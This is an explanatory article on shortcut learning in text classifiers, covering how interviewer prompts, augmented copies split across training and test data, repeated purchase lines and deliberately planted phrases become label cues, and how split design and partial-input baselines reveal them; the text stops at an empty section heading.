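# Shortcut learning in text classifiers: how fixed context becomes a label cue, and how augmentation design counters it

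## How fixed context can stand in for the item a classifier should judge

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as genuine e-mail and spam. Developers usually build one by collecting texts, labelling each with the correct category, and adjusting a model until its outputs match the labels. If some incidental feature of the collected texts lines up with the categories, the model can score well by relying on that feature and ignoring the part of the text that matters. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) links it to poor generalisation and weak resistance to adversarial inputs. One common remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered or newly written examples to the training data so that the incidental feature no longer lines up with the categories.

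### Detecting depression from the interviewer's questions

This has happened in screening for depression from interview transcripts. DAIC-WOZ is a public collection of 189 interviews in North American English. A hidden human operates the interviewer, an animated character called "Ellie" with a repertoire of 191 prompts. Each participant's score on an eight-item questionnaire determines the label, depressed or control. A classifier for this task should judge what the participant says.

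Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two versions of each model, one on the participants' answers alone and one on Ellie's prompts alone. They compared the versions by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On 35 evaluation interviews, a Longformer (a neural language model for long documents) scored 0.72 from the answers and 0.84 from the prompts. A graph-based network scored 0.85 and 0.88. Both models classified participants better from the prompts, which contain none of the participants' own words.

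The prompts carried this information because Ellie asked follow-up questions. Ellie could ask different participants whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, but a "yes" led to further questions, such as whether they still went to therapy. Most of these follow-ups came late in the interview. A Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's prompts did as well as one trained on all of them, while one trained on the first half scored only 0.60.

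In this example the participant's answers are the **target item**, the part of the text that should decide the label. Everything else in the input is **context**, including wording, topic, format, style and other speakers. A **label cue** is any feature of the input that predicts the label in a given dataset, such as Ellie's question about therapy. A **shortcut** is a label cue that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the task the dataset stands for. The therapy question would not predict the label in a clinic that asked it of every patient. The textbook precedent is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at German exhibitions in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse was responding to unconscious changes in its questioner's posture.

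Thirty-five interviews are a small sample, and later work by some of the same researchers gives mixed results. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 116 people. A Longformer scored 0.98 from the interviewer's side and 0.79 from the participant's. On the 47 held-out test interviews of DAIC-WOZ, however, the Longformer scored lower from the interviewer's prompts (0.53) than from the participants' answers (0.68), and the graph network scored only slightly higher from the prompts (0.62 against 0.59). The researchers had chosen each model's settings by its score on the development interviews, which inflates the development scores. The prompts do contain a cue, but how much it helps on new interviews is uncertain.

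Models not trained on labelled interviews get much less from the interviewer's speech. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, asked 11 open language models to rate 189 interviews against the same questionnaire. From the interviewer's speech alone, the median model had a 59% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 50%. The median over all Lin's rating set-ups, which included the participant's words, was 75%. Lin's measures differ from those of Burdisso and colleagues, but the contrast fits the view that classifiers learn most of this cue from the labels during training.

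### How training selects a cue

A classifier has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. For each training text xᵢ it outputs a probability for every possible label, and a loss function ℓ measures how far this output is from the correct label yᵢ. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the N examples:

loss(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The usual choice for ℓ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.9 gives 0.11, and 0.99 gives 0.01. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

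This formula does not refer to the part of the text that produced the prediction. Suppose one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every interview because of what the participant says, and another does so because of Ellie's follow-up questions. Both have a loss of 0.11, so the loss does not steer gradient descent towards the model its developers wanted. As *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) points out, a neural network has no access to its developers' intentions, and the training data often support several generalisations. A test set from the same collection has the same regularity, so it cannot distinguish the two models either. Scores rise further when copies of one text appear in both the training and test data.

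When two cues predict the label equally well, models tend to learn the easier one. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* with paired versions of the same question. In the easy version, the passage contained only one candidate of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question. In the hard version, it also contained other candidates, so the model had to recognise a paraphrase. BERT needed 250 training steps to reach 90% F1 on the easy questions and 350 on the hard ones. It needed 96 internal units to reach 91% on the easy questions and 384 on the hard ones. An older model scored 69% on hard questions after training only on hard questions, but 55% when easy questions made up 90% of the training data.

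*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes a mechanism by which learning an easy cue can keep a network from learning other features. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, the size of an example's gradient with respect to the model's output logit equals the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once an easy cue has raised the probability of the correct label to 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, which leaves little signal for learning the example's other features. For a simplified network with two interacting features, the paper proves that making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a small demonstration, neither longer training nor the usual regularisation methods got the network to use the neglected feature.

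A model can favor a less reliable feature because it is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. They built artificial data in which the intended feature was right 90% of the time and a competing feature 85% of the time, and they amplified the competing feature's signal 64-fold. Networks relied on the competing feature more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were nearly free of the bias. These experiments used synthetic numbers and images, so they bear on text only by analogy, but the analogy with the interviews is close. In the DAIC-WOZ training data, Ellie's prompts use 232 different words and the participants' answers use 5,858. A stock question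 is far easier to pick up than signs of depression scattered through free speech.

Researchers are less sure why networks learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026) summarises evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before correlations and more complex statistics, and that language models' early predictions follow plain word frequencies. It also suggests that networks may actually favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. On their account, a learner gives up a simple shortcut for a more complex feature only when there is enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity. More data can therefore lead a model to drop a crude shortcut, but it can also lead the model to learn a complex cue that is just as unreliable.

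### Measuring how much the context gives away

Mutual information expresses the strength of a cue as a number. For context C and label Y,

I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the uncertainty about it before one sees anything, in bits. H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the context. Take an invented set of 20 interviews with two possible contexts:

| Context | Depressed | Control |
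|---|---|---|
| Interviewer asks about therapy | 9 | 1 |
| Interviewer does not ask | 1 | 9 |

Half of the participants are depressed, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Each row splits nine to one, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. I(C;Y) is therefore 0.53 bits, and anyone who knows only the row can guess the label correctly 18 times out of 20. If each row were split five to five, I(C;Y) would be zero and the context would not help predict the label.

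*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies an equivalent test to single features, counting a feature as a cue if the probability of some label given the feature differs from that label's overall probability. Working with features also avoids overestimating I(C;Y). If every text in a dataset is unique, the full context identifies each example and hence its label, so a naive count puts I(C;Y) at its maximum even where there is no pattern to learn. A useful estimate has to come from recurring features, or from a classifier that is given only the context and tested on new texts.

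The number describes patterns in the data, which a given model may or may not use. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this by editing suspect patterns out of texts while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the model's prediction changed. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested and the related model RoBERTa on six. On film-review sentiment, they found patterns that correlated with the label but none that the models used. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports a similar contrast for rulings of the UK Employment Tribunal. A model trained only on 200 phrases that reveal the outcome had an F1 score of 56.1 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for a model trained on the full text. Yet masking those phrases at test time lowered the full-text model's score by only 1.4 points.

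Mutual information also leaves open whether a cue is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) draws that line by comparing training with deployment. It calls a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the label beyond what the core feature gives, and in deployment carries none. The definition is precise but slightly too narrow. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) retells an experiment by Shah and colleagues from 2020, in which each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck and either half fully determined the label. The trained networks' predictions followed the digit, and replacing the photograph changed nothing. Since the photograph already settled the label, the digit added no information and would not count as spurious, although a network that relies on it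 will fail as soon as the pairing breaks. (The 2026 paper revises the original result in part: by isolating the strongest components of such networks, it finds that they do pick up the photograph.)

### Repetition and association

Context can become a cue in two ways. In **repetition**, the same context recurs with one label, and a model can memorize the recurring words. In **association**, the contexts of different labels differ in topic, style or format, even if no passage occurs twice.

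*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a research centre that trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis in records from several hospitals. One hospital sees the condition more often because of its location or speciality. If that hospital opens every record with the same boilerplate, the boilerplate predicts the diagnosis, as do its physicians' writing style and formatting. None of these features reflects a patient's illness, and the classifier is less accurate on records from a new hospital.

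In opinion mining, a classifier may have to judge one opinion in a review, but the other opinions can stand in for it because they usually agree. In "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", for example, the task may be to judge only the opinion of the burgers, but the praise for the fries points to the same label. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, found that every opinion in the sentence agreed with the one being judged in 79.6% of the restaurant examples in a standard test set. A BERT classifier that was not given the dish or service to judge scored 80.6% on the restaurant test set, compared with 86.7% for the best of nine models. When the researchers appended opposite opinions about other things, such as "but poorest service ever!", that classifier's score fell to 30.9% and the best model's to 80.3%. Huang and Carley (2019), in *Parameterized Convolutional Neural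 Networks for Aspect Level Sentiment Classification*, had already reported that a plain network that was not given the item to judge scored 78.0% on restaurant reviews, while four networks designed for the task scored between 69.7% and 75.4%.

Repeated wording and associations between context and label need different remedies. A search for duplicate passages will find repeated wording, which researchers can also create deliberately by planting a phrase in the training texts of one label. The same search would miss the cue in the restaurant reviews, because that cue is the agreement between the opinions in a sentence and does not depend on repeated wording. Fresh wording for each example reduces repetition, but the association remains if the new texts keep the topic or tone that went with the label.

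### Context as legitimate evidence

Some classifiers need context to predict the label. One that decides whether a name refers to a person or a place has only the surrounding words to distinguish "Jordan missed the free throw" from "Jordan borders Iraq". This task would be impossible to learn from training data in which I(C;Y) was zero. Wider context can also help in classifying opinions. In *A Hierarchical Model of Reviews for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2016), a network given the whole review did better than networks given one sentence at a time in almost all the combinations of language and subject tested. In one example, a sentence looked negative in isolation, but the reviewer's remarks on the food and service showed that it was positive.

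Hermann and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature against that of an optimal classifier, because when two features are correlated, the best possible classifier uses both to some degree. Only reliance beyond that level counts as bias. The depression interviews are a borderline case. Ellie's operator asked about therapy because of what the participant had just said, so the question reflects real evidence and would keep predicting the label wherever interviewers followed the same habits. But the output of a classifier built on that question would reproduce the interviewer's own suspicion, and the classifier would be of little use where everyone is asked the same questions.

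## Augmented copies in training and test data

Developers use data augmentation to enlarge or balance a training set, but it can also repeat the same context under the same label until a model learns the context as a cue. A common method makes several altered copies of each labelled text, keeping the label and most of the wording. If developers then split the enlarged collection at random into training and test sets, most test texts will have a near-copy in the training data. A model can label those texts by recognising the wording, so its test score is a poor guide to how it would do on texts from elsewhere.

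A **random split** assigns examples to training or test data regardless of whether they share a source. A **source-disjoint split** keeps all examples from one source text, or one collection, on the same side. The difference between a classifier's test scores under the two splits depends on how the developers made the augmented copies.

### Four ways to make ten examples from one sentence

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether the product named in a sentence is a medicine. The name is the target item, and it determines the label. Ibuprofen is a medicine and shampoo is not. The developers have 100 source sentences, 50 per label, and turn each into ten examples, for a total of 1,000. They train on 80% of these examples and test on the other 20%. The source sentences for the two labels do not differ in topic or style.

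A simple rule that never uses the product name shows how well the context alone predicts the label. If a test context also occurs in the training data, the rule assigns that context's training label. Otherwise, it relies on any word that clearly goes with one label, and if there is no such word, it guesses.

**Item swap within a label.** An item swap replaces the target item and keeps the context. For example, "She left the ibuprofen on the kitchen table" yields nine more sentences, each with a different medicine on the same table. Under a random split, each of a test sentence's nine siblings has an 80% chance of being in the training data. The rule fails to find the context only if none of them is there, which has a probability of about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. All ten sentences have the same label, so the rule scores about 100%. Under a source-disjoint split, 80 source sentences and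 their copies go into training and the other 20 go into testing. None of the test contexts appear in the training data, so the rule picks labels at random and scores 50%.

The developers put five medicines and five other products into each of the 100 contexts. Each context now appears equally often with each label, so I(C;Y) is zero, and a rule that ignores the product name should score about 50% on either split. Researchers have approximated this design by manually editing film reviews until the opposite label fits.

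The lookup rule does worse than that on a random split. If the test sentence names a medicine, its context has only four other medicine sentences but five sentences about other products. The training data from that context therefore tend to contain more of the wrong label. A rule that picks the more frequent label is right only about 26% of the time, and one that picks the rarer label would be right about 74% of the time. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) describe the general effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Holding out an example makes its label rarer in the remaining data. They generated random data and held out one example at a time. A dummy model whose score was the negative of the average training label ranked the held-out examples perfectly. Developers can remove the effect by putting one example of each label from every context in the test set,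 which leaves four of each in training. A source-disjoint split also removes it.

**A fresh context written without knowledge of the label.** In this version of whole-context regeneration, a person or language model writes a new context for each example without knowing its label, leaving a gap for the product. The developers then fill the gap. No context recurs and the wording cannot depend on the label, so the rule scores 50% on both splits. The writer must not see the product name either, because "ibuprofen" reveals the label. This method occasionally produces an odd sentence, such as one in which somebody washes their hair with ibuprofen.

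If the writer knows the label when writing each fresh context, they might mention a pharmacy in 80% of the sentences about medicines and 20% of the others. No sentence occurs twice, but a rule that predicts "medicine" whenever a pharmacy appears, and "other" when none does, is right for 400 of the 500 medicines and 400 of the 500 other products, or 80%. Splitting by source doesn't change this accuracy, because pharmacies are just as common in the medicine sentences of the test set. Knowing whether a sentence mentions a pharmacy reduces the uncertainty about its label by 0.28 bits, from 1 to 0.72.

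| Design | Context-only score, random split | Context-only score, source-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Item swap within a label | about 100% | 50% |
| Each context with both labels | about 26% (50% if the test set takes one example of each label from every context) | 50% |
| Fresh context, label unknown to the writer | 50% | 50% |
| Fresh context, written for the label | 80% | 80% |

The last design is easy to adopt without noticing, because the natural way to get more examples of a class is to ask for texts about that class. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) reports that synthetic patent texts mentioned label names about twice as often as real patents, although this alone did not explain which labels gained from the synthetic data.

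If the score drops when a random split is replaced with a source-disjoint one, this suggests repetition between the training and test data. Even if the score doesn't drop, the data may still contain a label cue. In the pharmacy example, a classifier trained on whole sentences could score equally well on both splits while relying partly on the pharmacy. Developers can find this cue by training a second classifier on the contexts alone, known as a partial-input baseline, and testing it on new sources. In this example, the second classifier would score 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

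### Choosing what counts as a source

A source-disjoint split is the right test only if the classifier will be used on new sources. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) makes this point about the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets of measurements over time. In 24 of them, the split is questionable because recordings share a subject or other source. A model meant to classify new people should be tested on new people, but a model meant to re-identify known people needs new recordings of those same people, because a split by person would make its task impossible. Exact duplicates are harder to justify in either case, and 17 of the datasets have at least one test series identical to a training series. In PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series are duplicates of this kind.

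With text, the source may be a document, its author or the collection it came from. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) kept all posts by one user on the same side of the train/test split, because they share a writing style, a vocabulary and the user's risk status. Splitting by post would have left those cues in both sets, even without copied text. Holding out a whole collection is stricter, because it also removes cues from habits that many of its authors share.

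### The audit of 262,276 Reddit posts

Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, examined a large collection of texts that had been augmented before being split into training and test sets. The texts came from five public datasets, largely of Reddit posts, and had four labels: anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. The labels mostly reflect the forum where someone posted, so they indicate a self-declared condition rather than a diagnosis.

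The classes were uneven, with 127,276 original posts on suicidal ideation and 500 on schizophrenia. Synonym replacement and random word deletion had produced 113,081 altered copies, which brought the three smaller classes up to fixed sizes. Each schizophrenia post had 69 copies on average. Like the item swap in the worked example, these methods keep a post's label and nearly all its wording.

The researchers randomly split the records into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They then used two methods to search the training data for records related to the 26,228 test records.

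The first was a near-duplicate search called MinHash-LSH, which treats each post as the set of its runs of five consecutive words. The Jaccard similarity of two posts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. MinHash condenses each post to 128 numbers, each the smallest value that a different hash function, a fixed scrambling procedure, gives to any of the post's runs. The chance that two posts agree on any one number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of numbers on which they agree estimates it. Checking every test record against every training record would take 5.5 billion comparisons, so locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) groups posts by parts of these lists, and the search compares only posts that match on at least one part.

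With a threshold of 0.8, this search flagged 7,622 test records, or 29.1%. It can miss copies in which only a few words have changed. A 100-word post has 96 runs of five words, and replacing one word in the middle changes five of them. Two replacements far apart lower the similarity to 0.81, and a third lowers it to 0.73, which is below the threshold.

The second method traced each copy back to its parent, the post it came from. The file identified the copies but not their parents, so the researchers inferred that each copy's parent was the most similar original post in the same class. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity of TF-IDF vectors, which gives more weight to rare words and ignores word order. A few scattered edits barely affect this measure. A parent and all its copies form a lineage group, and a test record counts as linked if any member of its group is in the training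 data.

By this standard, 13,164 test records (50.2%) had a related record in the training set. Of these, 11,219 were altered copies and 1,945 were original posts whose copies were in the training set. Nearly half of the test records were about suicidal ideation and had no copies, so the overall figure understates the problem in the augmented classes. In the other three classes together, 97.5% of test records had a related record in the training set.

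| Class | Original posts | Altered copies | Test records linked to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 5,210 | 34,790 | 99.5% |
| Depression | 16,209 | 43,791 | 94.7% |
| Schizophrenia | 500 | 34,500 | 100% |
| Suicidal ideation | 127,276 | 0 | 0% |

The differences between the classes match the arithmetic in the worked example. The typical depression group had three members, so a test record has two relatives, and the chance that neither is in the training data is 0.2², or 4%. This is close to the 5.3% of depression records without a link. For a schizophrenia post with dozens of relatives, the chance is practically zero.

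Removing near-duplicates would not have repaired this split, because 5,588 (30.0%) of the 18,606 test records that passed the first search still had a relative in training. These counts are somewhat uncertain because the parents were inferred, and the method may have picked the wrong one where several originals were almost identical. Still, nearly every copy had a very close original. The median similarity between a copy and its inferred parent was above 0.98 in every class, and only nine copies fell below 0.5.

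Boulila and colleagues then rebuilt the split in the opposite order. They first divided the 149,195 original posts 70/15/15, then added to the training data only the copies whose parents were already there. The new test set had 22,380 posts, all originals. The near-duplicate search flagged 0.4% of them, mostly reposts and standard texts, and leaving out these and other close matches did not change the results. The researchers could not check for shared authors or discussion threads because the merged file no longer included that information.

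The best evidence that copies affect scores comes from the schizophrenia class. Boulila and colleagues report an F1 close to 1 for this class when copies of its 500 posts are on both sides of the split, and between 0.62 and 0.77 on the rebuilt split. Schizophrenia made up 13% of the old test set but only 0.3% of the new one (75 posts), which probably explains some of the drop. F1 falls when a class becomes rarer because false positives make up a larger share of the posts assigned to it. For example, a classifier that finds 77% of schizophrenia posts and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would have an F1 of 0.87 on the old test set and 0.74 on the new one.

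The copies helped when they were used only in the training data. A simple word-based classifier trained with the copies had a macro-F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) of 0.748 on the rebuilt test set. The same classifier scored 0.489 when trained only on the original posts, with an F1 of 0.06 for schizophrenia.

### Whether traces of augmentation could mark the label

The Reddit file may contain another cue, which would remain in the training data even with a source-disjoint split. All 113,081 altered copies belonged to the three classes other than suicidal ideation. Synonym replacement and random deletion can leave traces, such as an unlikely word in an ordinary phrase or a missing article. A model that learned to spot these traces could rule out suicidal ideation without using anything the author wrote about their state of mind.

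This is an inference from the make-up of the file, but the possible cue is large. A rule that detected the traces perfectly, and labeled a post "other" if it had one and "suicidal ideation" if it did not, would be wrong only for the 21,919 unaltered posts in the other classes. It would be correct for 91.6% of the full file, compared with 51.5% for always choosing "other". An actual model would gain less because real traces are harder to detect, especially in a copy with only one or two changes.

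This cue would raise the score on a random split, where the test data also contain copies, but lower it on the rebuilt split. No test post there is a copy, so the rule would assign every post to suicidal ideation. The final system of Boulila and colleagues, which averaged three models, put 19% of the depression posts in that class. However, people write about the two conditions in similar words, which could explain the errors without the traces. The system also reached an F1 of 0.884 for anxiety on unaltered posts, so it cannot have relied mainly on the traces. When the researchers masked typical Reddit vocabulary in the test posts, the score barely changed, but they point out that masking a list of words cannot rule out stylistic cues. A direct test would be to add copies to the suicidal-ideation class in the same proportion as in the other classes, retrain the models and compare the errors.

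A trace of this kind can mislead a fake-news detector. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on real articles by people and fake articles by people and ChatGPT. One detector detected 99.9% of the machine-written fakes in a collection of celebrity news but only 78.0% of the human-written ones. The detectors were also much less accurate on real articles paraphrased by ChatGPT than on the originals, and tended to label the paraphrases fake, which suggests that they had partly learned to recognise machine-written prose. Adding paraphrased real articles to the training data reduced the bias.

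SMOTE, a popular augmentation method for tables of numbers, makes new examples of a rare class by taking points between existing ones. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) notes that this can give a yes-or-no symptom a fractional value. Real records code such a symptom as 0 or 1, so a value of 0.4 marks a record as synthetic and therefore as a member of the rare class.

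### How much the scores fall

Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, compared scores from a conventional and a corrected way of preparing data, using Reddit posts of at least 500 words from six mental-health forums. In the conventional procedure, developers cut the posts into passages, duplicate passages from the smaller classes until all classes are equally large, and only then split the data into training and test sets. Passages from the same post and exact duplicates therefore end up in both sets. In the corrected procedure, Hammad and Rababah split the posts first, then cut them into passages and duplicated passages only in the training data.

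| Model | Macro-F1, split last | Macro-F1, split first |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 |

The fall from about 0.96 to 0.67 in the paper's summary is the result for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The paper also describes nearly perfect scores for all models under the old procedure, but the published figures show such scores only for XGBoost. Logistic regression's score fell by less than three points. Under the old procedure, a developer would have thought XGBoost was 27 points better than logistic regression, when the real difference was about one point.

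Flexible models can memorise individual passages more easily, which probably explains much of XGBoost's fall. Flexibility cannot be the whole explanation, because logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both give each word or word pair a weight, yet the support vector machine lost seven times as much. How closely a model fits its individual training examples also seems to matter.

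The old procedure spread both related passages and exact duplicates across the split, so the comparison does not separate their effects, and neither is quite the same as a reworded copy. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) isolated the role of copies more cleanly, though it used telephone customers' records rather than text. Applying SMOTE before the split raised F1 for customers who cancelled their contracts by an average of 13.1 points across ten kinds of classifier. About 36% of the synthetic training records had been built from records in the test set. The inflation disappeared when Roy kept the same faulty order but replaced SMOTE with class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count for more and creates no new records. Working on the data before the split did harm in this case because it put material from the test records into the training data.

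It is unclear how common the mistake is, because many papers do not describe the order of their steps. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examined 71 papers that propose methods of this kind. Of these, 34 state that resampling was confined to the training data, and 36 do not say. The reported numbers in the remaining paper imply that the researchers resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. The survey also cites Vandewiele and colleagues, who in 2021 found more than 20 studies that reported nearly perfect scores for predicting premature birth. Those scores fell sharply when the data were split before resampling.

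### Repeated purchases

Copies can also end up in both training and test data without augmentation. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied classifiers that assign a product code to a line in a purchasing record, such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". The study used 1.26 million purchases by the state governments of California and Washington. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split about 61% of the test lines in each state had a text that also occurred in training. Gupta compared this with a split that put all lines with the same text on the same side.

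The random split overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points across three word-based classifiers, two states and four levels of detail in the codes. At the most detailed level in California, the overstatements were:

| Model | Random split | Split by text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 43.0% | 34.5% | 8.6 points |
| Naive Bayes | 45.9% | 40.8% | 5.1 points |
| DistilBERT (a small neural language model) | 43.8% | 40.4% | 3.4 points |
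| Class centroid | 23.3% | 21.9% | 1.3 points |

(Gupta calculated the differences before rounding.)

How each model works explains much of this order. A nearest-neighbour classifier returns the code of the most similar training text, so when a purchase is repeated in the training and test data, it can copy the code. A centroid classifier compares a text with the average of all training texts for each code, and one repeated line barely changes that average. In most comparisons, repetition did not improve the results of a baseline that always gave the most common code.

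These differences are much smaller than the gap between familiar and unfamiliar texts within the random split. Naive Bayes, a classifier based on word frequencies, was right for 56.0% of the test lines whose text it had seen in training and 31.9% of the others. When the data were split so that no text appeared in both training and test, its accuracy fell only to 40.8%, rather than to about 32%. Gupta gives two reasons. Splitting by exact text still leaves similar texts and brand names on both sides, and it makes the training data more varied, which helps the model. A third reason is probably that the unfamiliar lines in the random split are mostly one-off purchases, which may be harder to classify, because a text that recurs often will almost always have a copy in training. Splitting by text also tests the model on common purchases in wording it has not seen.

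The overlap was larger here than in the Reddit audit, yet the overstatement was far smaller than the 29 points that XGBoost lost in the study by Hammad and Rababah. The share of test examples with a copy in training is thus a poor guide to the size of the overstatement. Much depends on how reliably a copy's label predicts the test example's label. An augmented copy has its parent's label by construction, whereas buyers often give the same text different codes. In California, 47.6% of the lines had a text that appeared with more than one code, and even a perfect lookup could not exceed 79.4% at the most detailed level.

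The effect of duplicated examples also depends on the score used. Gupta's figures are for accuracy, which counts every line equally. Macro-F1 gives each class the same weight, which magnifies the effect because developers duplicate the rare classes most. Copies also help less when a model already does well on new texts. There is therefore no standard correction to subtract from a published score.

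Repetition can also reverse the ranking of two models. In Washington, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 87.5% on the random split and DistilBERT scored 87.1%. When repeats of a text were kept on the same side of the split, DistilBERT scored 83.0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 79.5%. A developer relying on the random split would have chosen the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is the weaker model for new texts.

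The definition of a source also changed the results. When Gupta held out whole suppliers in California, naive Bayes scored 33.7%, seven points lower than with the split by text, even though some texts still appeared in both the training and test data.

A purchasing system in use, however, also has to code repeated lines. A commercial product developed by Gupta's company first looks for an exact match among a customer's already coded purchases and uses the model only for the rest. In one month, reviewers at three organisations accepted 32.4% of the model's 1,084 suggestions for these remaining items. This is close to the 31.9% that naive Bayes scored on unfamiliar texts in California, and well below its 45.9% on the random split as a whole. The similarity is suggestive at best, because the organisations used different codes and their acceptance rates differed by up to nine percentage points.

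## Phrases planted in the training text

The cues in the interviews, forum posts and purchasing records arose by accident, so researchers had to infer what they were and how much models relied on them. That reliance is easier to measure when researchers plant the cue themselves. They add a word or sentence to the training texts, or apply a style, more often for some labels than for others, and then test the model on texts with the pattern reversed. If they change nothing else, the drop in accuracy shows how much the model relied on the cue.

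### From a single word to a writing style

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven kinds of cue in three datasets. The simplest was the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. The researchers deleted the word wherever it already occurred, then inserted it at the start of a random sentence in some of the reviews. For a review with r stars, the probability of insertion was

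P(insertion | r) = λ(r − 1)/4

The parameter λ sets the strength of the correlation. With λ = 1, every five-star review contains "honestly", half of the three-star reviews do, and no one-star review does. The researchers trained models with λ at 1, 0.8 and 0.6. One test set followed the training pattern with λ = 1. Another reversed it, so that one-star reviews always contained the word and five-star reviews never did.

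At full strength, the word supplies 0.48 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify a rating. A rule that guesses five stars when the word is present and one star when it is absent would be right on 40% of the normal test set and none of the reversed one. BERT, trained on 9,500 reviews, scored 63.4% on the normal test set and 36.4% on the reversed one.

The other cues were less uniform. In one version, the researchers picked at random from 15 phrases with similar meanings, including "honestly", "frankly speaking" and "to tell the truth". In another, they opened each review with a sentence about where its author supposedly wrote it, usually a country for high ratings and a city for low ones. They also had the language model Llama 2 70B rewrite reviews in formal or casual language, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

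The last two cues were in beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for palate, or how the beer feels in the mouth. The researchers attached a passage about aroma to reviews with high palate ratings and a passage about appearance to those with low ones. In the final version, they attached an aroma review with the same rating as the palate review.

| Planted cue (λ = 1) | Dataset | BERT, normal test | BERT, reversed test |
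|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | Yelp | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| One of 15 synonyms | Yelp | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Country or city | Yelp | 65.0% | 38.1% |
| Formal or casual language | Yelp | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | Yelp | 60.4% | 33.3% |
| Aroma or appearance passage | Beer | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Aroma review with the same rating | Beer | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The losses were larger on Go Emotions, which has only 1,619 training examples, all short comments labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. With "honestly" as the planted word, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4% on the normal test set to 20.3% on the reversed one.

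BERT's reliance on the word fell quickly as the correlation weakened. On Yelp, the gap between the two test sets was 27.0 points with λ = 1, 8.5 points with 0.8 and 2.8 points with 0.6. The information the word carried about the label fell more slowly, from 0.48 bits to 0.29 and then 0.19. One likely reason for the difference is that with λ = 1 the absence of "honestly" rules out five stars, whereas with λ = 0.8 a fifth of five-star reviews lack it. The cue also hurt performance on unmodified reviews, where BERT scored 54.0% after training with λ = 1 and 61.0% after training with λ = 0.6.

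Larger models' scores generally fell less, but the drops varied. With the "honestly" cue, the score of Llama 2 7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT, fell by only 4.6 points on Yelp but by 48.9 on Go Emotions. Its successor, Llama 3 8B, relied more on some cues. When the researchers reversed the link between formality and rating, Llama 3 8B's macro-F1 on Yelp fell by 25.1 points, compared with 3.0 for Llama 2 7B. The researchers suggest that a better model may pick up subtle cues more easily.

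They also tested three methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none resisted every cue. One of them, A2R, selects the sentences that seem relevant to the label and classifies the text from those alone. It lost only 0.4 points when the cue was sentences about countries and cities, which it could leave out. But it lost 29.8 points when the cue was formal or casual language, more than BERT's 19.3, probably because every sentence it could select carries the style.

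### Topics as cues

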